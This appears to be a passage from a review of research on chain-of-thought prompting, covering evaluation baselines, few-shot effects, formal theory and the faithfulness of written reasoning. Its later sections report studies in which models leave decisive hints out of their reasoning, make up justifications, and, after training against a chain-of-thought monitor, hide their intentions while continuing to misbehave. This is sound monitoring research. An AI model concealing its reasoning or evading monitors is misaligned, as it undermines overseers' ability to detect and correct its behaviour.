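Firmer instructions helped, but models still answered a third of the GSM8K questions at length when the prompt forbade any working under any circumstances. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports similar results for other models. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote visible reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Strictly demanding only the answer made models comply more often but lowered their average accuracy by about 15 points.

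### One model, two gains

The most accurate model that Ariel and colleagues tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. Chain of thought raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones.

The calculation at the start of this section explains most of the difference. Let C be accuracy with chain of thought and F accuracy with forced answers. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

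requested accuracy = wC + (1 − w)F

Subtracting this from C gives

gain over requested answers = (1 − w)(C − F)

A model therefore keeps only a fraction 1 − w of its gain over forced answers. Qwen4-Max answered 79% of the questions at length, so the formula predicts a gain of 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The table shows the same calculation for the smaller set of 100 questions per benchmark that Qwen4-Max shared with the other models.

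| Benchmark | Long answers, w (%) | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Predicted gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |

Because w varies so much between models, the choice of baseline also changes which models seem to gain most. The model in the opening example gains 40 points over forced answers and 8 over requested ones. A second model that never reasons unprompted might gain 20 points by either measure, so it would rank second under the first baseline and first under the other. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models and found that switching baselines changed the order of 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Changing only the prompt template changed the order of 4% to 8% of pairs.

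The correction fixed much of this on mathematics. The researchers judged each ranking against the ranking by gain over requested answers. On MATH-500, ranking by gain over forced answers put 84 of 406 pairs in the wrong order, while ranking by corrected gain misordered only 24. On GSM8K, the correction reduced the number from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring program also accepted right answers in the wrong format.

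The correction failed on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, which the researchers had held back until they finished the other analyses. The corrected gain put 88 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 84 for the uncorrected gain. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so answer length is a weak indicator of reasoning there. Chain of thought also added only 0.7 points for the median model, and small differences between the baselines were enough to reorder models.

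Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply for it can change the answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote long answers to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, yet it scored 36.2% on requested answers and 50.7% on forced ones. Unprompted reasoning cannot explain why the forced score is higher. Neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning, so the better one is whichever matches how people will use the model.

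Measuring gains against the wrong baseline can lead a team to use chain of thought on the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that uses it for the third of its models that gain most and asks the rest for the final answer. On MATH-500, choosing models by their gains over forced answers lost 13.08 points per chosen model compared with choosing by gains over requested answers. The opposite mistake, choosing by gains over requested answers when the other models' answers will be forced, lost 2.42 to 3.00 points on the three main benchmarks. A team unsure how it will run its models can split a small trial between the two kinds of answer, which limited the larger of the two possible losses on all four benchmarks.

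### Why plain demonstrations looked harmful

The same problem affects few-shot prompting. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions with only their answers before the query. These demonstrations lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points compared with requesting an answer to the query alone. When they forced answers both with and without the demonstrations, the demonstrations raised average accuracy by 2.87 points.

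Models answered 43.7% of the questions at length without demonstrations and 4.0% with them. The demonstrations showed short answers, and the models copied that format instead of working through the problems. Suppose a model reasons on a tenth of the questions, and is right 90% of the time when it reasons and 25% when it doesn't. It scores 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 25 = 31.5%. If demonstrations raise its direct accuracy to 28% but stop it from reasoning, its score falls by 3.5 points, although its direct answers have improved by 3. Forced answers never include reasoning, so comparing them shows only the improvement in direct accuracy.

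On BIG-Bench Hard, the demonstrations raised accuracy by 21.72 points with requested answers and 5.65 with forced ones. Most of the larger gain came from formatting, because models put their answers in the required box 56% of the time without demonstrations and 99% with them. When the scoring program accepted answers outside the box, the gain with requested answers fell to 1.42 points.

### Which claims about small and large models still stand

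Sprague and colleagues compare kinds of task, and Ariel and colleagues compare models, so their findings are compatible. Ariel and colleagues also re-tested Sprague and colleagues' main finding and two claims from 2022 about model size. They tested the size claims on eight series of models. The models in each series came from the same family and generation but had different numbers of weights.

| Claim | Benchmark | With requested answers | With forced answers |
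|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic tasks gain more than language tasks (Sprague and colleagues) | BIG-Bench Hard | By 14.5 points | By 18.2 points |
| Gains grow with model size (Kojima and colleagues) | GSM8K | 4 of 8 series | 3 of 8 series |
| | MATH-500 | 7 of 8 series | 4 of 8 series |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 series | 8 of 8 series |
| Chain of thought lowers the accuracy of the smallest models (Wei and colleagues) | All three | 0 to 3 of 8 series | 0 to 3 of 8 series |

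Step-by-step prompting clearly helps more on symbolic tasks, and results from models forced to answer directly strengthen this conclusion somewhat. Studies that only request a direct answer probably understate the gain most on mathematics, where it is largest, because models reason unprompted more often there than on BIG-Bench Hard.

Small models no longer generally lose accuracy with step-by-step prompting. Wei and colleagues found losses in most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but those models date from 2022. Their comparison is probably sound, because it used plain demonstrations, which nearly stopped unprompted reasoning in the newer panel of models. The small models themselves have more likely changed, since they now have instruction tuning and can often write out steps that lead to the right answer.

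Whether larger models gain more from step-by-step prompting depends on the benchmark and the baseline, and eight model series are too few to settle the question. More capable models, which are not necessarily larger, seem to gain more when the baseline is forced direct answers. On MATH-500, each extra point of accuracy on forced direct answers went with 1.07 more points of gain over them. When accuracy and gain were both measured using requested direct answers, the figure was 0.03. On GSM8K, the relation was too weak to establish with either baseline.

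The difference matters for a more recent claim by Meincke and colleagues (2025) that chain of thought most helps models that do not reason unprompted. Ariel and colleagues point out that this result rests on requested answers. A small gain in a strong model may mean only that the model was already reasoning. The small gain is still the relevant one for someone who sends ordinary requests, since the prompt adds little to what the model already does.

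### Tasks where written reasoning lowers accuracy

Step-by-step prompting lowers performance on some tasks. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for such tasks in psychology, where experiments had found that people sometimes do worse after putting their thinking into words. They expected models to do worse too only if the cause of the human difficulty also applied to models, which was the case for three tasks.

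- *Artificial grammar.* The model saw 15 strings that followed a hidden pattern and judged whether a new string did too. People can often sort such strings without being able to state the pattern.
- *Face recognition.* The model saw a face and had to find the same person among five others, all of whom fitted the same description (age group, hair colour and so on).
- *Rules with exceptions.* The model labelled ten vehicles, received corrections and repeated the list until it got every one right. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it exactly.

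The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first two tasks. For the third, it gives the average number of passes through the list, where fewer is better. The researchers did not run Gemini on the third task.

| Model | Grammar, direct | Grammar, reasoned | Faces, direct | Faces, reasoned | Passes, direct | Passes, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
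| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | 44.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | 97.8 | 94.8 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 54.6 | | |

Liu and colleagues suggest that language is poorly suited to fine visual detail and complex patterns, and that it favours simple, general rules. In the vehicle task, a model that reasoned seems to have relied on the feature that predicted the label correctly 80% of the time, even though its prompt gave the correct label for every vehicle.

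The most quoted figure from "Mind Your Step (by Step)" is that OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 36.3 points lower on 440 grammar problems than GPT-4o answering directly. This compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A better comparison uses GPT-4o alone, which scored 94.0% on those problems when answering directly and 62.5% with chain of thought.

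The researchers relied on asking the models to answer directly, but this probably didn't cause the losses. By the formula above, unprompted reasoning in the baseline shrinks losses as well as gains, so the true losses could be larger.

In three other tasks, thinking in words makes people perform worse but generally does not hurt models. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, where its direct answers were close to guessing. It made no clear difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water. It usually helped models choose the best of four flats from long lists of features, which people must hold in memory but a model can reread in its prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the way they adapted these tasks for models could also have removed the harm seen in people.

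All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence from 2026 comes mostly from questions about images. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 13 benchmarks about where things are in a picture. Chain-of-thought prompts lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. In the five OpenAI models tested, including GPT-5, they changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points in either direction.

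To test what the reasoning drew on, each picture was replaced with a plain grey image and the option "Cannot determine from the image" was added. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76.4% of the time when it answered directly and 43.4% of the time with chain of thought. Another model, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, described the cave entrance at the bottom of the grey image and gave coordinates for it.

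In *FEWMMBENCH* by Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026), adding reasoning to the demonstrations lowered accuracy in every model tested. The researchers suspect that the reasoning introduced irrelevant or invented detail. A program extracted the answers by pattern matching, so scoring errors could also explain part of the drop.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) used forced answers as the baseline. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reasoning, eight open models stayed within 2.3 points of their direct accuracy, so length alone did not cause the loss. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered less than a point.

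The models answered from the content of the text they had written. Zhang used pairs of drawings that differed only in which of two shapes was in front. When models answered directly, swapping one drawing for the other moved the answers by up to 76.5 points on a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the image. When Zhang kept the model's own written description fixed and swapped only the drawing, the answers moved by 2 to 9 points. In 57% of the cases where reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one, the description ended with a false statement about the shapes. In another 24%, the statement was true but the model then chose the wrong option.

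On this account, reasoning helps with an image when the model's written description is more accurate than its direct answer, and hurts when it is less accurate. Six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, did not lose accuracy, because they described the shapes about as accurately as they answered directly. When a swapped image conflicted with their own correct description, three followed the image. The other three, which Zhang had run with reasoning off, followed their description, as the open models did.

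Reasoning can lower scores on text-only tasks too. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on single characters, turning on thinking mode lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score with one demonstration and barely changed Gemma4-31B's. Both models were already close to perfect on several tasks, so reasoning could improve their scores only slightly there and could still introduce mistakes.

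## Why written steps help, and whether they show the model's reasoning

A model writes a chain of thought using only the prompt and its own weights, yet doing so raises accuracy, mostly on mathematics and logic. One explanation is that writing the steps lets the network do more computation in sequence. Another is that it helps the model connect facts that rarely appear together in the training text. Either could be true even if the written steps were a poor record of how the model reached its answer.

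### More steps than layers

The first explanation has three premises:

1. *One pass through a model has a fixed number of layers.* Each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. A longer prompt adds positions but no layers.
2. *Some problems need a chain of dependent operations that grows with the problem.* Each operation has to wait for the result of an earlier one.
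3. *The model reads back every token it writes.* A result that the last layer finished in one pass becomes an input to the first layer in the next.

A model that writes its steps can therefore carry out many more operations in sequence than one that answers immediately.

Take five cups at positions A to E, with a ball under the cup at A. Someone makes four swaps:

| Swap | Position of the ball afterwards |
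|---|---|
| A and C | C |
| B and C | B |
| C and E | B |
| B and D | D |

If the swap of B and D came first, the ball would end at B, so the order matters. A model that writes the ball's position after every swap needs only the last position and the next swap at each step, while a model that answers directly has to work through all the swaps within its layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) points out that the same kind of problem arises in following characters through a story, analysing chess moves and predicting what a program will do.

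Not every long problem is like this. A coin that starts as heads is still heads after an even number of flips, and the order of the flips doesn't matter. A network can therefore process all the flips at once and check whether the total is even. The numbers in a long sum can also be added in any order. However, models do not always find such shortcuts. On the coin questions in an earlier section, PaLM 2-L lost track of the coin after three people.

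Tracking the cups has a partial shortcut too. A network could merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,000 swaps to ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so any fixed number of layers eventually falls short, but possibly only on sequences longer than anyone would use.

### The formal results and their assumptions

To make the argument exact, theorists compare transformers with circuits, networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, whose size grows no faster than some power of the input length, and whose gates can include ones that take a majority vote. According to *On the Expressive Power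 of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without writing out steps inside this class.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a limit of this kind for ordinary arithmetic. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its width grows no faster than a power of the input length, there is some length of expression that it cannot evaluate directly. The proof assumes that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class whose circuits may slowly get deeper as the input gets longer. Most theorists believed this assumption when the paper was written, but it had not been proved.

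They also proved that a transformer with five layers, five heads per layer and a fixed width can solve expressions of any length if it writes steps like these:

```
(2 + 3) × (4 + 1) − 6
= 5 × (4 + 1) − 6
= 5 × 5 − 6
= 25 − 6
= 19
```

Each line does one operation and copies the rest. Feng and colleagues describe the gain as extra "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the solution. Their theorem uses remainders after division by a prime so that each number fits in one token. When they trained transformers on this task and three others, direct answers were mostly below 60% accurate, while models that learned from worked solutions solved the problems and could handle longer ones than they had seen in training.

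Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of tokens a transformer writes before answering affects what it can compute.

| Written tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a program can compute with memory of about log n |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including following the cups |
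| About n² | Also whether a route links two points in a network of one-way connections |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is also a fixed power of n |

For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which so few written tokens would help. The larger gains come from a construction in which each written token records one step of an ordinary computer program.

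Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed that the model rounds every number to a fixed number of digits. This is more realistic than the assumption in earlier work that precision grows with the input. Without written steps, such a transformer cannot solve every problem in TC⁰. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In their experiments, transformers without written steps needed a great many layers to combine a series of rearrangements, such as swaps of cups, or failed to do it. Those that wrote steps succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers.

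These proofs show what a model could do with the best possible weights, but not that training finds those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered architecture. The impossibility results apply only to sufficiently long inputs and don't give the length at which a particular model fails. The proofs therefore explain why written steps can help, but they can't show that GPT-3 needed them for a school arithmetic problem with four operations.

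### Linking facts that training kept apart

The number of layers also can't explain why steps help with short chains. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopaedia page on France names the capital, and the page on Paris describes its climate, but few pages link France directly to the climate of Paris. If the model first writes that the capital is Paris, each step relies on a connection that was common in its training text.

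In symbols, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the values of B

Suppose 90% of a region's villages lie on chalk, and 80% of villages on chalk have vineyards but only 10% of the others do. The chance that a village in the region has a vineyard is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that has read about the region's soil and about how common vineyards are on different soils, but never about the region's vineyards, has no direct estimate of this figure. It can still work out the figure by first considering which soil a village is likely to lie on, then how likely a vineyard is on each soil.

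Prystawski and colleagues proved that such steps reduce error in a simple case, where variables form a chain and the model is trained only on neighbouring pairs. For two variables that never appeared together, the best direct prediction in their setting treats all values as equally likely. Reasoning through the variables in between gives an estimate closer to the truth.

They then trained small transformers on samples from artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, and held out pairs of variables that were strongly related but not neighbours. Writing intermediate values improved the predictions only when each training sample covered a small neighbourhood of the network. The models did about as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Training on local samples and then reasoning also took far less data than training on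 samples containing all the variables.

These experiments used artificial data, so they show that the structure of the training text can make reasoning useful, but they don't measure how much of the benefit in a commercial model comes from that structure. The two explanations also cover different problems. The climate question takes only two lookups, which should fit easily within dozens of layers. The cup problem requires a long sequence of updates but no facts from training.

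### What rows of dots can do

Researchers can use filler tokens, such as the rows of dots in Wei and colleagues' control, to separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of written content. Each dot gives the model another position to compute at but contains no facts or results.

Writing dots in place of reasoning steps shouldn't increase the number of operations a model can do in sequence. Later positions can read the activations at earlier dots, but only in layers above the one that produced them. A result can return to the first layer only through the choice of a written token, and a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed. Dots can still let the model do more operations in parallel.

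*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can use a string of dots in place of written steps to solve problems designed for the test. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million weights to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when each column is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because both columns of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, which ends in zero. Different dots can add different pairs at the same time, and the next layer can check whether a third item completes any of them. The network reached 100% accuracy with dots, but its accuracy stayed low without them, even with five times as many training steps. On a second task, it reached 94% with dots.

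The network learned to use the dots only after training on solutions that broke the problem into independent parts. Training on solutions whose later steps depended on earlier results, as in ordinary written reasoning, did not work. Pfau and colleagues also note that a transformer with any reasonable number of dots is still limited to TC⁰, so dots cannot replace written steps on long sequential problems.

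Filler dots did not help LaMDA, Claude 2 or GPT-3.5. Larger models have since become able to benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two large open models five demonstrations that contained filler, and put up to several hundred dots, numbers or letters between each question and its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with filler.

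| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter in a linked fact | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Chain of equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

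Filler before the question did not help. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5 also benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning, even when it wrote the filler itself.

Brauer and colleagues found the missing steps in the activations at the dots. When the model had to add two facts, the first fact appeared at early dots, the second at later ones and the total just before the answer. A decoding method that used only the activations recovered the intermediate values 82–94% of the time. To test whether the model used them, the researchers replaced the activations at the dots with those from another question. On the one-fact task with 100 dots, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates.

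These results limit the second explanation, since a large model can connect a fact with a calculation without writing the fact down. They do not contradict the first, because each task needs only a short chain of steps that fits within the model's layers, and the models already solved some of the problems in a single pass without filler.

### What it means for steps to be faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. It is easy to confuse with other qualities. Steps are correct if their statements are true and follow from one another, useful if writing them makes the right answer more likely, and readable if a person can follow them. The table shows four cases in which written reasoning has some of these qualities but not others.

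| What the model writes | Correct | Useful | Readable | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 trays of 4 make 11. 7 + 11 = 18", and it answers 18 because of that sum | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A sound argument for option B, when a hint in the prompt had already settled the answer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Accurate working in private abbreviations, on which the answer depends | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
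| A row of dots that raises its accuracy | No claims | Yes | No | No |

The first row matters for finding mistakes, because a faithful chain shows where the model went wrong. The second row is worrying for anyone using the chain to check why a model gave its answer.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers test faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt that they know will influence the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. The hint might be a statement that an expert favours option B, or a set of demonstrations in which the first option is always right. If the model switches to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning has left out something that changed the answer.

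Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention biasing features planted in their few-shot examples. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models disclosed the hints they used, and found that the disclosure rate was often below 20%. Brauer and colleagues reported substantially higher rates in other settings. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found cases where models made up reasoning to justify an answer even without a planted hint, in questions that asked them to compare two things.

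Simple hints are a special case because the model only has to copy a letter from the prompt and doesn't need to write anything about it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern with harder hints, and Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, reports the same pattern in eleven other models. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when a hint required a calculation, they wrote it out where a reader could see it.

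When models rarely mention an influence that decided their answers, this shows that a chain of thought can leave out something decisive, but the written steps may still contribute to the answer on problems the model has to work out.

### Cutting and changing the chain

A more direct test is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. In the baker's problem from an earlier section, a researcher could replace "3 trays of 4 make 12" with "3 trays of 4 make 15" and let the model continue. If it now answers 22, the answer depends on that step. If it still answers 19, either the answer did not depend on the step or the model corrected the error. A researcher could also cut the chain short and ask for an answer. If the answer does not change, the missing text did not affect it.

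Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind on commercial models. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), they found signs that the reasoning may not be faithful, especially in larger models. A larger model can solve more problems without writing out steps, so its answer depends less on the text. An unchanged answer may therefore reflect an easy problem more than a misleading explanation.

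Du and colleagues measured the effect of every step without altering any of them. They had a model stop after each step and continue 50 times from there. The importance of a step is

importance = share of continuations that reach the original answer after the step − share that reach it before the step

In one solution to a competition geometry problem, the model checked its work twice, in passages that look equally important on the page. The first check, of the problem set-up, changed nothing, but the second, of the coordinates of one point, uncovered a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

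The researchers applied this to 180 mathematics problems from six benchmarks, with ten solutions each from three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. They counted a step as consequential if they could be confident that it changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were rare, making up only 1.8% of steps in the test set for the smallest model. Almost every solution to the hardest competition problems contained at least one, but many solutions to easier problems had none.

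They also used the measure to test the effect of a cue suggesting a verdict. Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode on, read 100 accounts of personal conflicts and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. Adding the cue raised its agreement with the suggested verdict from 37% to 95% and lowered the share of responses containing a consequential step from 58% to 15%. The cue had mostly settled the verdict before the model wrote anything, and even the steps that mentioned the cue usually did not change the verdict.

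The measure finds steps that change where a solution is heading, but Du and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss routine steps the solution relies on. Suppose a model always writes "3 trays of 4 make 12" at a certain point. All 50 continuations from just before that line will then include it, so the line's measured importance is zero, even if the model could not reach 19 without it.

The same limit weakens one of their conclusions. With reasoning mode on, the share of responses whose chance of being right was above 50% at every step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that the model has effectively solved these problems before it begins to write. But each chance reflects all the reasoning the model would go on to write. A high chance at the start shows that the model reliably solves the problem, but the model may still need to write out its reasoning to do so.

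### Whether a reader can find the steps that matter

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. All the readers were models, so the results do not measure how well people would do. The researchers scored each reader on how many consequential steps it found and how often its choices were right. Even a perfect reader could not get a perfect score, because the measurements of importance contain random error. The best untrained reader, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion weights, scored about one-ninth of the achievable level on problems from the main benchmarks.

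Training the readers on measured examples helped, but mostly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained readers rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, close to the achievable limit, but only 8–16% were in correct solutions, where the limit was 72%. Some of this difference may arise because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the line that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

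It is therefore hard to tell from a fluent solution which steps decided the outcome, particularly when the solution is correct. This affects methods that train models by having a reader score each step. The text may still be useful, because a step's influence depends on how the model would have continued, which the text partly records.

### What models can solve without writing

If a model can solve a problem without written steps, the steps need not show how it did so. The more problems models can solve this way, the less their text can reveal about their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that this ability increased with better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity in base models, and with some changes to model architecture. A base model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token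 as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

The researchers also looked at controllability, or how well a model can shape what its written reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easily a reader can monitor a model, but expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by draganover, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

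The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view from its own tests, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models had managed.

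Changes in architecture can weaken the first premise of the sequential argument. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, so it can perform many more sequential operations per token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues (2025) proved that such models can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, with the same number of iterations. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If so, part of its ability to reason without written steps may come from extra passes through its layers, and its number of layers understates how many steps in sequence it can work through without writing them down.

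### When the text must carry the computation

A model must use its written steps to compute the answer when a problem needs a longer chain of dependent operations than the model can complete internally and the model has no shortcut. Whether these conditions hold depends on the model as well as the problem.

| Problem | Must the model write steps? |
|---|---|
| Adding 7 and 12 | No, since a few layers are enough |
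| The climate of France's capital | No for a model that links the two facts internally, though writing "Paris" may help a weaker one |
| A coin that 50 people may have flipped | Only if the model has not learned to count the flips |
| A ball under one of five cups after a very long run of swaps | Yes, beyond some length that depends on the number of layers and loops |
| A multiple-choice question with the answer hinted in the prompt | No, since the model can copy the hint |

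An evaluator can use the forced answers described in the previous section to check whether a particular model relies on its written steps. If the model is nearly always right when it has to answer at once, its steps on that problem may be an explanation written for the reader. If its forced answers are no better than guesses but it does well with a chain of thought, the written text almost certainly contributes to the result. The evaluator can then change a single step to see whether the answer depends on it.

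Even when a model uses its written steps to compute an answer, the words may not mean what they appear to mean. Levy and colleagues (2025) suggest treating written reasoning more as a place where the model stores intermediate results and reads them back than as a message to a reader. A model could use ordinary words to stand for something else, just as it can use dots as room to calculate. Baker and colleagues found that strongly training a model to avoid being flagged by a program that monitors its chain of thought can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. However, Emmons and colleagues found that when a task requires written reasoning, models struggle to evade a monitor without significant help.

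## Worked demonstrations for models that already reason unprompted

In 2022, worked demonstrations helped mainly by getting models to write out their steps, which newer models often do unprompted. A demonstration could still show such a model the expected answer format or a method it lacks, but it could also lead the model away from a better solution of its own.

### A gain that came from the scoring program

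Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and some also contained up to eight worked demonstrations. The standard GSM8K scoring program took the last number in the reply as the answer, so it extracted 12 from one reply whose box contained the correct answer, 6. The researchers changed the program to read the box. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

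| Prompt and scoring | GSM8K, tuned | GSM8K, base | MATH, tuned | MATH, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 91.58 | 84.69 | 81.64 | 70.60 |
| No demonstrations, program reads the box | 95.83 | 90.27 | | |
| Eight worked demonstrations | 95.75 | 90.52 | 81.30 | 75.82 |

With the original scoring program, the demonstrations seem to add 4.2 points to the tuned model's score on GSM8K. With the corrected one, the model solves one fewer problem out of 1,319 when given demonstrations. The demonstrations had mostly taught the model to end its reply in a way the original program could read. Results from blanking out parts of the demonstrations, under the original scoring, are consistent with this. Accuracy fell as the researchers replaced first the questions, then the steps and finally the phrase "So the answer is" with "xxx", which brought it back to the level without demonstrations.

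They then scored every prompt with the corrected program and tested whether demonstrations helped. Eight examples, chosen in seven ways that included random choice, similarity and diversity, mostly did no better than the zero-shot prompt. Using two to six examples raised scores by about 0.2 points at best. Examples with solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally worked better than ordinary ones but seldom beat the zero-shot prompt. Worked demonstrations clearly helped only weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

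This last contrast is partly a matter of definition, because Cheng and colleagues call a model strong if it does better without demonstrations than with them. Their conclusion that strong models ignore the demonstrations goes too far. They based it on finding that scrambling the words of the demonstrations seldom lowered accuracy much, and that Qwen2.5-7B attended little to them while writing. But Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without demonstrations and 182 with eight, and only 91 of these were the same problems. The demonstrations therefore changed whether the answer was right on 183 problems, helping about as often as they hurt. Outside mathematics, they could do much more harm. On logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, they lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 83.73% to 8.63%, which is below guessing, and the researchers saw models repeat themselves or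 write nonsense.

Worked demonstrations may still help a capable model with problems that go beyond its training. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports tests on models trained on three-step problems. Two demonstrations made no difference on new three-step problems, where accuracy was already 99%, but raised accuracy on seven-step problems from 82.53% to 90.93%.

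### Long reasoning traces that lower accuracy

Demonstrations written for 2022 models may be too crude for a reasoning model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, therefore used full reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrations. For each query, they retrieved the traces whose questions were most similar to it. They tested Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained on its output.

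Every model was less accurate with traces than without them, and the losses grew with the number of traces. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one trace lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the losses were 1–5% with one trace and 4–8% with three. The distilled models lost accuracy even though they had been trained on reasoning in the same style.

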